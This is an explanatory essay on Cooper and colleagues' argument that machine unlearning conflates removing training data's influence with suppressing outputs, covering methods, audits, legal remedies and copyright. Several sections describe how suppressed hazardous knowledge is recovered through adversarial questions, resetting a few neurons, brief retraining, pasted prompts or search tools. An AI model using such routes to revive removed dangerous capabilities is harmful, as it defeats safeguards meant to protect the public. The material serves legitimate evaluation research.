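# Cooper et al.'s argument that machine unlearning does not do what policymakers think

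## The paper and the two goals it separates

Machine unlearning methods are meant to make a trained AI model behave as if it had not learned chosen data, or to stop it from producing chosen content. Researchers and policymakers have proposed them as a remedy for models that learned from private records, copyrighted pictures or dangerous chemistry. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that the term covers two different goals, removal and suppression. Removal means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the model, while suppression means making chosen content less likely to appear in its output. They hold that achieving one does not guarantee the other, and that unlearning therefore cannot be a general remedy for copyright, privacy or safety problems.

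The paper grew out of conversations around a workshop on generative AI and law in Washington. A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee led the work, and the first version came out in December 2024 with 35 authors from machine learning, law and policy. The critique came from within the field. Sanmi Koyejo, for example, also co-authored one of the few removal methods that come with a mathematical guarantee for neural networks. The revised version of October 2025 has 37 authors, including the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, whom the others had thanked for discussion the year before. The paper was an oral presentation in the position paper track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

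The thesis is the same in both versions. In 2024 the authors listed four "mismatches" between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do, and in the revision they added a fifth, on unintended consequences. They also put copyright first in the legal discussion, dropped a table of four questions for policymakers, and moved to an appendix the definitions of what one might want a model to unlearn. The argument depends heavily on those definitions, so the appendix is worth reading.

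### Why a model is not a database

A language model or an image generator consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters start out random. A training program takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's output with them, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the comparison checks how much probability the model gave to the word that came next. The program repeats this with one batch after another, and the largest models are trained on trillions of words.

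Each shift starts from the numbers that the earlier shifts produced, so an early example affects how the model responds to every example after it. By the end of training, its contribution is mixed into parameters that millions of other examples also shaped. A company can find a customer's row in a database and delete it without changing the other rows, but a model doesn't store its training examples in rows. Even when a model reproduces training text word for word, as sometimes happens, that text is not stored in a labelled stretch of numbers that an engineer could blank out.

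Deleting the original file does not change the model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) that the information stays in the parameters. An outsider who can only query the model can often detect it with a membership inference attack, a way to infer from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data.

This is a problem for anyone with a legal duty to erase data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have organisations delete their personal data, often called the "right to be forgotten". The EU passed the law in 2016 and it took effect in 2018. Cao and Yang had already coined the word "unlearning" in 2015 for systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", according to Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues in *We Should Distinguish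 Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), but the GDPR and similar rules motivated most of the early research that followed. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes Cao and Yang's own technique, in which the learning algorithm works from sums computed over the data, so forgetting a record only requires correcting a few sums. This doesn't work for a neural network that learns batch by batch, because it has no small set of sums to correct.

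Cooper and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning on arXiv, where computer scientists post their work, as of 4 December 2024. Of these, 428 dated from 2024, more than from all earlier years combined. Only 106 mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Cooper and colleagues did not search the full texts, so 106 is a minimum, but it fits their account of how the field changed. In their view, once models could generate text and images, people began to worry about the models' outputs as well as whose data they were trained on, and extended the term "unlearning" to cover the new concern.

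### What one might want a model to unlearn

Removal concerns the model's parameters. It starts from a forget set, the training examples whose influence someone wants gone. Suppression concerns what users see, and it can act on the model or on the software around it. Cooper and colleagues define three possible targets for removal and suppression.

Observed information is data that the model was trained on. The paper's example is a sentence stating that Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567. The target for removal could be that whole sentence, the number inside it, or every training example that mentions Susan.

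Latent information never appeared in training, but someone can derive it from the patterns the model learned. Suppose the training data say that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party on Thursday, and elsewhere that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model may then supply the conclusion that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. (It may be wrong. Carlos might attend by video call.)

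Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that amount to knowledge of a subject or a skill. Cooper et al. use "Spiderman" as their running example and also give Marie Curie, Cubism, justice and mathematical reasoning. They admit that nobody can say where latent information ends and a higher-order concept begins, and they decline to draw the line because the paper is not about "ontology or metaphysics."

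The vagueness matters little, because the important distinction is between observed information and everything else. Removal works only on the contents of a forget set, which is a list of training examples. Carlos's whereabouts cannot be on that list because no example states them. One could delete the party invitation or Susan's address, but both may be harmless, and the person asking for deletion may have no claim over either.

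### Removing data

The surest way to remove data is to discard the model and train a new one without the forget set. Researchers call this retraining from scratch, and often the "gold standard". It almost trivially guarantees removal, since data left out of training cannot influence the new model's parameters. However, each request requires a full training run.

Structural removal provides the same guarantee with less computation by organizing training so that deletions are easier to handle later. The best-known scheme is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing updates between them. The system answers a query by combining the answers of all the models. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022)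 explains that each example is in exactly one shard, so a deletion affects only one model. To save a little more computation, the developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the parameters before each new slice. Retraining can then restart from the last save before the deleted example was added.

Suppose a developer splits 1,000,000 examples into 20 shards of 50,000 and doesn't use slicing. One deletion means retraining on 5% of the data, which takes 5% as long as a full run if training time grows in proportion to the data, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If k requests fall at random and the developer handles them in one batch, the expected number of shards they touch is 20 × (1 − 0.95^k). Twenty requests touch about 12.8 shards on average, which means retraining on nearly two thirds of the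 data. A hundred touch about 19.9, which means retraining on almost all of it. Handling requests one at a time is no better, because twenty deletions at 5% each add up to a full run. A developer who can predict which data people will withdraw can reduce the retraining by keeping those data together in a few shards.

With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but each constituent model has less data to learn from. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* reports that this reduces accuracy little on simple tasks, but that complex tasks need help from other techniques, such as starting from a model already trained on something else. Sarmasarkar and colleagues call methods with an exact guarantee largely impractical at scale. Developers also cannot add the scheme to a model after training it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta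 did not train on isolated shards. Nobody can now make it compatible with a method that needs them.

Approximate removal starts from the existing model and changes it until it is provably close to a retrained one. "Close" needs some care here. Training is partly random, and the order of the examples alone is enough to change the final parameters, so two runs on identical data give two different models. One therefore has to compare distributions, that is, which models each procedure would produce over many runs and how often. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write the condition in its general form:

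$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model retrained without the forget set, and 𝓛 stands for the distribution of each. Dist is the chosen distance measure, and τ is the tolerance. Exact removal requires the two distributions to be identical.

A popular way to measure the distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. It has two settings, ε and δ, and requires that for every set S of possible models

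$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, give or take one chance in 100,000.

Proving such a bound for a neural network is hard. Most earlier proofs needed a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) shaped like a single bowl, or at least one whose smoothness could be calculated. The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) needs neither. One version begins by scaling the parameters down until their overall size is under a fixed cap, which limits how much a model that saw the forget set can differ from one that did not. It then trains further on the retained data only, capping the size of each update and adding random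 noise after it. None of these steps uses the forget set, and the noise gradually masks whatever difference is left. The steps damage the model considerably, and ordinary training afterwards repairs it. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero before it recovered.

The method still assumes that someone can list the forget set exactly and still has the retained data. The standard is also a little weaker than the formula suggests, since the authors mainly compare their result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy treatment. They tested the method on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the data. The larger one reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18, and 50% after 23 passes, while retraining took 30. In a test on a bigger network, they unlearned only newly added final layers; the rest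 had been trained on public data. They say the method becomes harder to scale as the number of parameters grows. Llama 3 405B has about 20 million times as many parameters as their larger classifier.

Many developers skip the proof and use a method that seems to work. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit to test such methods. They repeatedly trained and unlearned models, each time choosing at random which batches of data went into the forget set, and then tried to guess the choice from the finished model alone. If removal has worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. The better they are, the larger ε must be. Methods with proofs gave very small lower bounds on ε, which is consistent with their guarantees but doesn't prove them. Methods without proofs, such as further training on the retained data or running training in reverse on the forget set, often gave bounds above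 50 or 60. At ε = 50 the factor in the formula is about 5 × 10²¹, so the condition rules out practically nothing. Two of the three auditors also helped design one of the methods that passed, but the gap between the two groups is far too wide to be explained by bias.

### Suppressing outputs

Most unlearning methods for generative models are designed to make certain content less likely to appear in the output, not to match a retrained model.

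Further training pushes the model away from the content. The simplest form, usually called gradient ascent, is the reversed training that did badly in the audit. It raises the model's error on the chosen text, so that those words become less probable. Researchers have offered it as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, while Yoon and colleagues class it as suppression. Its place in both families suggests how muddled the field is. Other versions train the model to answer "I don't know" instead of giving the unwanted answer, or distort its internal activity on a topic until its answers become useless.

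Model editing replaces one association with another. Yoon and colleagues classify Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 attempt to make a language model forget Harry Potter as model editing because it trains the model to give replacement answers.

A developer can also leave the parameters unchanged and use a system prompt or an output filter. A system prompt is hidden text that the developer adds to the user's input, such as an instruction not to discuss a certain person. Cooper and colleagues consider such instructions generally imprecise. An output filter is software outside the model that checks each answer and blocks some of them before the user sees them. The filter is often a model itself, and it also makes mistakes.

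These methods require much less computation than retraining. They can also block latent information and higher-order concepts, with varying success, because blocking pictures of "Spiderman" doesn't require tracing him back to particular training examples. None of these methods guarantees that the model could never produce the content.

Filters have a further weakness when anyone can download the model. When Meta releases a Llama model, it publishes the parameters, also called weights. A filter is a separate program that normally runs on a company's own servers, between the model and the user, so it isn't included in the download. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model without a filter or system prompt unless they add one. Changes to the parameters are included in the download, but the new owner can train the model again.

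### The quarrel over the word

Cooper and colleagues accept that people now call all of this unlearning and, with some reluctance, organise their paper around that broad usage. They write that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning information from a model and look more like alignment, the general term for getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

Yoon and colleagues go further in a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the standard of success, and call everything else by its own name, such as suppression, editing or refusal. Their main complaint is that the term implies a guarantee that most papers never test. On WMDP, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards,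 researchers count a lower score as more unlearning, although it does not correspond to the deletion of any well-defined part of the training data. Another benchmark, TOFU, includes a comparison with a retrained model, but several later papers left it out and only checked that the model failed to give the right answer, which a model that refuses every question would also do.

Their best example concerns a company that trains a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to unlearn them. The company could suppress the solutions by teaching the model to decline those problems. In their conference slides, Yoon and colleagues explain that the suppressed model still solves new problems, while the retrained one loses the ability. If the other firm objects to its work being used to build that skill, suppression does not address its complaint.

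The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Yoon and colleagues consider a suggestion to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as data unlearning and behaviour unlearning, and call it a reasonable compromise so long as each qualifier has its own standard of evidence. Cooper and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "removal" and "suppression".

Triantafillou, another of Cooper's co-authors, and colleagues offer a rival to the stricter proposal. They would call the deletion of a specified forget set "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for cases where the forget set is only a sample and the aim is to remove the whole concept behind it, as if the model had never trained on any example of that kind. In their illustration, the forget set holds two circles and a star. After untraining, the model can still recognise circles because plenty of others remain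 in the data, whereas unlearning removes that ability.

Two groups tried to define "unlearning" in the same year and chose different definitions. Either definition therefore seems unlikely to spread beyond specialists any time soon, which favours leaving the word alone and asking each time which goal the speaker has in mind. If a regulator ordered a company to "unlearn" a set of photographs, one proposal would require the company to remove the influence of those photographs, while the other would require it to remove the influence of everything of the same kind. As people use the word today, the company might respond by installing a filter.

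## Why neither goal achieves the other

If a company responds to an order to unlearn photographs by installing a filter, it changes what its users see but leaves the model unchanged. Cooper and colleagues base their case on five gaps, which they call mismatches. They argue that suppression doesn't achieve removal, that removal doesn't achieve suppression, that a model is not the same as its outputs, that outputs are not the same as their uses, and that both kinds of unlearning can damage knowledge nobody wanted to lose. Better engineering could fix some of these problems, which are limits of today's methods, but others would remain even with a perfect method.

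### Suppression leaves the data's influence in the model

Researchers usually judge suppression by prompting the model and checking that the unwanted content no longer comes out. But the parameters can hold information that those prompts don't bring out, so a model can pass the check without having lost any of it. This is obvious for a filter, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Evidence is needed only for methods that change the parameters, because one might hope that they remove the data's influence along with the answers.

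*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Two of the methods work through the prompt without changing the model's parameters, and they did badly even on ordinary questions. The other four change the model itself. They scored between 0.77 and 0.999 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors. A second model then wrote adversarial questions covering 40 facts about two of the fictional authors. The four unlearned models leaked the answer 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning.

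Unlearning may have failed less completely than these results suggest, because the study lacks a control. Gupta and colleagues calculated the resemblance score by comparing their models with one never trained on the two authors, but they report no attack on that model. Some answers are easy to guess, such as their showcase leak, that a writer named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The automated grader also made mistakes. It agreed with a human annotator in only seven of ten cases, and it counted as a leak an answer that his parents were an architect and a journalist, when in his biography they are a florist and a game developer. If a never-trained model would have scored 60% through lucky guesses and lenient grading, unlearning had 27.5 percentage points to remove, and the best method removed 14.7 of them, or about half. Measured against a baseline of zero, the same method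 removed only a sixth.

But guessing can't explain every output. One model correctly answered that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and another reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the other author's parents shaped his writing. Some of the data's influence clearly survived, but it is hard to say how much.

Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. In work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material on computer security. They concluded in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. The researchers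 then dropped the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

In several of these models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons (the small units that make up a network's layers) made the model rank some of the suppressed answers first again. A few dozen neurons could hardly contain all that knowledge, so the rest of the network probably still did. With some unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and later layers then lower its ranking. With others, text about security disrupts the model's computation.

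Another common test is to train the model a little further and measure how fast the lost knowledge returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that such tests often put new information into the model, so a model that answers correctly afterwards may have learned the answer from the test. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed an experiment in 2024 that avoids this problem. According to 新智元, they retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts and then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

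In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, using a billion tokens (word pieces) of each. They trained a second model on the English alone, which gave them the control that the TOFU study lacked. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster.

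They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to copy the same English-only outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. The two copies behaved alike before they were trained on Korean, so the difference between them must lie in their parameters. An experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean gave the same result. This is strong evidence for Cooper and colleagues' argument, because it holds even when suppression is as good as it could be.

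### Removal doesn't rule out similar outputs

After removal, the model still generalises from everything else, and may generalise its way back to something very like what the developer deleted.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a creator's work. None of these images is an unlicensed copy of a copyrighted Mickey Mouse picture, but the model still produces a recognisable Mickey when prompted with "Mickey Mouse". The researchers treat it as a stand-in for a model retrained without the copyrighted pictures.

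CommonCanvas doesn't show that a model can generate Mickey Mouse without training on images of him. As Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, its training set contains personal photographs with Mickey in them, some taken at places like Disney World. The example does show how hard it is to draw up the forget set, because an engineer who searched for Disney's own images would miss these photographs. Cooper and colleagues raise the same problem with Spiderman and people in Halloween costumes. The engineer could also delete images of comic books, spiders, anything red or blue and anything shaped like a human, but the resulting model could generate little. For a company facing a court order today, it may hardly matter whether the model produces a character because of missed images or because it generalises from other images. The distinction matters for the future, because better search tools would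 help to find missed images but would not prevent generalisation.

Their other example is weaker. They write that a model might still generate a particular phone number after all the data associated with it is removed, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. But picking digits at random might also produce that number. Seven digits have 10 million combinations, and a person who saw the right one would have no way to recognise it. Learned patterns could improve the odds, but the output would still be a guess. If everyone at Susan's workplace has a number that differs only in the last four digits, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

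In cases like this, removal actually does limit the outputs. Suppose a retrained model gives Susan's number with probability p. An unlearned model that meets the differential privacy condition then gives it with a probability of at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$$

If p is one in 10 million, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is about 1 in 97,000 per answer, nearly all of it due to δ. With exact removal, the probability is p.

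The argument's force depends on how well the remaining data predict the information someone wanted removed. They hardly predict a phone number, but they predict a famous character very well, with ordinary facts somewhere in between. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested unlearning on facts from large encyclopedic datasets and found that a model can use related knowledge to infer an apparently forgotten fact. Even related facts to which the model assigned low confidence substantially weakened the unlearning.

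### A model is not the same as its outputs

Cooper and colleagues use an example to show that changing a model's parameters cannot by itself determine what the model outputs, because the output also depends on the prompt. Suppose a person's data is removed by full retraining, the most thorough method available, but the records of similar people remain. If someone then enters her address and a few demographic details, the model can combine them with what it learned from the other records and reveal something sensitive about her health.

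Cooper et al. connect this problem with what Shumailov and colleagues called "ununlearning" in 2024, where a user puts the removed knowledge back through the prompt and the model can reason with it as if it had never been removed. This is less worrying when the knowledge is a secret, because a user who can paste it in already has it. It is more worrying when a user has a technical document but can't follow it, because the model can still explain it using reasoning abilities that the removal didn't affect.

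Tools make the problem worse, because the user no longer has to supply anything. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) examines agents, which are models that can call other software such as a search engine. After unlearning, one model completed the sentence "Stephen King is often referred to as the 'King of ...'" with "Fantasy". With a retrieval tool, it gave the right answer, "Horror". A second round of training taught the agent not to call the tool for this question, and its answer became "abilia", which hides the fact but is nonsense.

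Researchers who work on differential privacy can object that the health example isn't a leak. If the model would produce the same inference about her with or without her record, the record revealed nothing. The model learned a general pattern, which is what people want from medical data, and a standard that forbade such inferences would forbid most of statistics.

Both sides have a point, since they are protecting different things. If the complaint is that a company used her record without permission, retraining the model from scratch without it resolves the complaint. Cooper and colleagues partly concede this, writing that inferences from other data may not be an issue where the complaint was lack of consent, so long as the remaining data and the prompt were processed with proper consent. But if she wants nobody to find out that she is ill, retraining isn't enough, because the model could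 still infer her illness from other people's records. The example is therefore good evidence that removing a record can't keep its contents secret, though it is poor evidence that the removal failed.

### Outputs are not the same as their uses

The most ambitious hopes for unlearning concern safety. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, claims that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those that would help malicious users make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

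Cooper and colleagues reply in part that dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from harmless knowledge. A developer could remove material that is dangerous enough by itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but much of the danger comes from combining harmless pieces. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, yet few people want a model without that knowledge. Cooper and colleagues also cite research in which further training on unrelated, harmless text brought back a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards.

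Whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is dangerous depends on what the reader already knows and how they intend to use it. The same paragraph may help a student pass an exam or give someone else a step they were missing to cause harm. Unlearning changes the model, so it can't control what readers know or intend.

That is true of every safeguard that acts on a model, including refusals and filters, so it is a weak objection to unlearning in particular. The interim report's modest wording, "can help" and "certain", is also compatible with nearly everything in the reply. A measure that makes a weapon harder to build is worth having even if a determined expert can get around it. The reply does refute the stronger idea that unlearning alone could make a model safe.

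Cooper and colleagues describe the hope for a model that can do "everything but X". They compare it to computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody knows how to build a PC that runs every program except the ones that break the law, because lawful and unlawful programs use the same operations. They note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also lacks the many other uses of a general-purpose machine.

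The comparison works for only some values of X. A model can lack Korean and keep its other abilities, at least at the small scale at which Lee and colleagues built theirs. Korean has its own script and vocabulary, which aren't needed for English. Toxic chemistry is harder to separate from other knowledge because it has no script of its own. "Helping with fraud" isn't a body of knowledge, so there is nothing in particular to remove.

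### Damage to what nobody targeted

Parameters serve many functions at once, so a change aimed at one piece of knowledge tends to affect others. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王敏, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes an extreme case from Shi Zenglin's group at Hefei University of Technology. The group had applied an existing unlearning method to a model that reads both text and images. When asked which city a certain person lived in, the model repeated a single word over and over. It gave the same word when asked the colour of the person's hair, which was visible in the photograph, yet it would do very well on a test that only counts leaked secrets.

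The group's own method first trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the private data. It then compares the resulting parameter changes with those that training on knowledge worth keeping would make, and discards the large ones that conflict. According to 王敏, models treated this way still refused the private questions in fluent sentences and largely kept their ability to read medical images of eyes. So the damage varies a great deal with the method, and researchers can reduce it. But the treated model has still learned to decline, and Shi himself points out that "I don't know" may reflect only this learned refusal.

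Cooper and colleagues warn that deleting some facts from the training data may change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated. If full retraining changes those answers by more than the random variation between runs, they depended on the deleted facts. Removal is supposed to eliminate that dependence, so "damage" is a doubtful word for the change, though the developer may well regret it.

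### Will the methods get better?

Cooper and colleagues tell judges and policymakers that technical solutions are unlikely to "improve significantly anytime soon". They offer little separate argument for this, and the mismatches alone don't establish it. Engineering can't control what a reader does with an answer, but whether anyone can efficiently turn suppression into removal is an ordinary research question.

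For methods that modify an already trained model, the forecast has held up so far. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve such methods and found rapid progress but little clarity about what counts as success. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, reports that no standard evaluation yet reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting. Without one, it is hard to know whether the field is improving.

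Rebuilding more of the model gives better results. Lee and colleagues first suppress a capability in the usual way and then use distillation (training one network, the student, to copy another's outputs). A student that starts from random parameters learns the suppressed model's behavior without inheriting the capability that remains in its parameters. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a reflection by a co-author of the paper, explains that ordinary suppression is easy to undo because "the structure that supports the capability has never left", so further training only has to reconnect it.

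Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, N is random noise and β sets its scale. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. More damage makes the hidden capability harder to recover, but the repair then takes more computation. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation. If the training run cost $100 million, the method would still cost $60 million to $80 million. The bigger saving is in sorting the data, since developers had to label only 0.01% of it.

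A developer can also filter dangerous material out before training. Models trained on filtered data have resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, in tests of up to 300 million tokens. Filtering is the "gold standard" applied in advance, and it has the same weakness that someone has to decide what to leave out. It also produces only one fixed model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents an alternative, developed with AE Studio, that adds a separate group of neurons, or module, for each category of sensitive knowledge. When the model trains on a text about virology, only the virology module can change. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those texts. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four categories gives 16 possible models.

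Anthropic reports that this method matched data filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and resisted relearning about as well, while an unlearning method applied after training was easy to reverse. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks, and they haven't tried it at the scale of the largest models. They also warn that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

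The forecast was therefore too pessimistic about removing a whole capability, at least in small models. Distillation and removable modules narrow the gap between suppression and removal, and the modules also avoid harming the rest of the model. Distillation makes the forget set a little easier to assemble, because a sample of Korean text was enough and nobody had to find every Korean document. Neither method affects what a user can paste into a prompt or look up with a search tool, or what anyone does with the answer.

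Distillation and modules also do little for a person who wants her own data removed. In distillation, the student model still trains on the full, unsorted dataset, with the suppressed model's outputs as its targets, and there is no proven limit on how much of any one record passes to the student. With modules, the developer must choose the categories before training, and one person's phone number is unlikely to be among them.

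## Unlearning as a remedy in copyright cases

Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning could help AI companies answer takedown notices like those copyright owners already send to websites, as some people hope. Their argument is mainly about US law.

US copyright protects original expression, such as a particular picture or paragraph, but not the facts and ideas in it. Anyone may draw a hero who climbs walls, but a drawing that looks too much like Spiderman may infringe, even if the artist traced nothing. Courts decide case by case whether the new work's expression is "substantially similar" to that of the old one.

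Some copying is lawful under the defence of fair use, which can protect uses that give a work a new purpose or character, such as parody. Courts also consider the effect on the market for the original. An AI company may make copies when it collects a dataset, when it trains a model on it, and when the model produces something close to a protected work. Each kind of copy needs its own analysis. Cooper and colleagues note that in the closest earlier cases, courts accepted intermediate copies made to create something new. The researchers expect courts to be less tolerant of outputs that are substantially similar to the original.

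Courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on Westlaw's material, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. This matters for unlearning because if training on a work is lawful, the owner has little basis in copyright for demanding that a company remove the work's influence, and the dispute is mostly about outputs.

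### Suppressing or removing a protected work

Suppression, the seemingly natural remedy for infringing outputs, is hard to apply because, according to Cooper and colleagues, no program can compute substantial similarity. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not another. A method that stops a model from imitating one picture of Mickey Mouse may not work for a different picture of him. A broader filter would catch more, but it would also block parodies and other characters in similar colours. Whether a picture is lawful can also depend on what the user does with it, which the software usually has no information about. For example, someone who generates a Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be liable.

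This argument is strong for characters and much weaker for text, since a program can easily check whether an answer repeats forty consecutive words of a song. A company can also choose to block more than the law forbids, because its users have no general right to a picture of Mickey Mouse. Overblocking is more serious when a judge orders it, because the court is then suppressing lawful expression.

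Cooper and colleagues also point out that a filter for Spiderman must be able to recognise him, which probably means someone trained it on pictures of him. Even if a company removed every trace of Spiderman from the model, the wider system would still contain information about him. This wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants all of that information gone, but it hardly matters to an owner who objects to the pictures that users receive.

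Cooper et al. argue that removal is too broad because it may prevent lawful uses of a work along with unlawful ones, and too narrow because other copies and derivative works stay in the training data, as the personal photographs of Mickey did in CommonCanvas. For any one character, though, the more one complaint applies, the less the other does. A model that can still draw Mickey Mouse after removal can also still draw a parody of him. By contrast, removing a little-known illustrator's work might well leave a model unable to reproduce or parody it.

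Despite these objections, Cooper and colleagues write that suppression could be acceptable if courts accept the empirical evaluations, so long as judges weigh the practical limits and the effects on unrelated content. A judge would need to read such evaluations carefully. If a company tries 1,000 prompts and reviewers find no infringing pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 infringing pictures in a million requests. That limit holds only for prompts like the ones in the test.

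### Retraining as evidence of copying

To win, a plaintiff must prove copying, because someone who independently creates a similar work doesn't infringe. An AI company might try to use retraining to show that its model didn't copy. Suppose an artist complains that a model's picture looks too much like hers. The company trains a second model without her work, enters the same prompt and gets another similar picture. It then argues that her work can't have caused the first model's picture.

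Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The company would have to show that the second model trained without her work, which is very hard when the dataset may contain duplicates or other people's works based on hers. Those other works may be lawful and still carry her expression into the model. If her picture appears on fifty websites, removing one copy from the training data probably changes nothing, so the company could run the test fifty times, removing a different copy each time, and conclude that none of them mattered.

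If a model retrained without the artist's work produces something quite different, she could also argue that removing her work caused the change. Cooper and colleagues find this "perhaps more convincing, but also flawed", because training is partly random and the change might be due to chance.

Cooper et al. don't discuss repeating the experiment, which would largely meet this objection. An expert could train several models with her work and several without it, generate many pictures from each, and ask reviewers to score how similar the pictures are to her work without knowing which model made them. If her work made no difference, and there were three models of each kind, all three trained on her work would score higher than the other three by chance only once in 20 times. With five of each, the chance would be one in 252.

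The reviewers would still have to decide what counts as similar. The experiment would also take six to ten full training runs. Nobody will pay for that in an ordinary case about one of the largest models. Using smaller models would cost less, but they tend to memorise less, so the experiment could miss a real effect.

Repetition doesn't fix the company's version, because any stray copies of the artist's work stay in the data every time. Those copies make the two groups of models look more alike than they would if her work were absent. Finding no clear difference is therefore poor evidence for the company, though finding one is still good evidence for the artist.

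For long passages of text, a court may not need any of this. In GEMA v OpenAI, a German collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court rejected OpenAI's claim of independent creation (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and its chatbot produced recognisable versions when GEMA's lawyers asked for the words of a named song. The judges considered the lyrics too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

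### Whether the model itself is a copy

Cooper and colleagues set aside the question of whether a model's parameters can themselves be a copy of a work. This is a large omission, because the answer determines whether suppressing outputs can ever be enough. An output filter would not remove any unlawful copy contained in the parameters.

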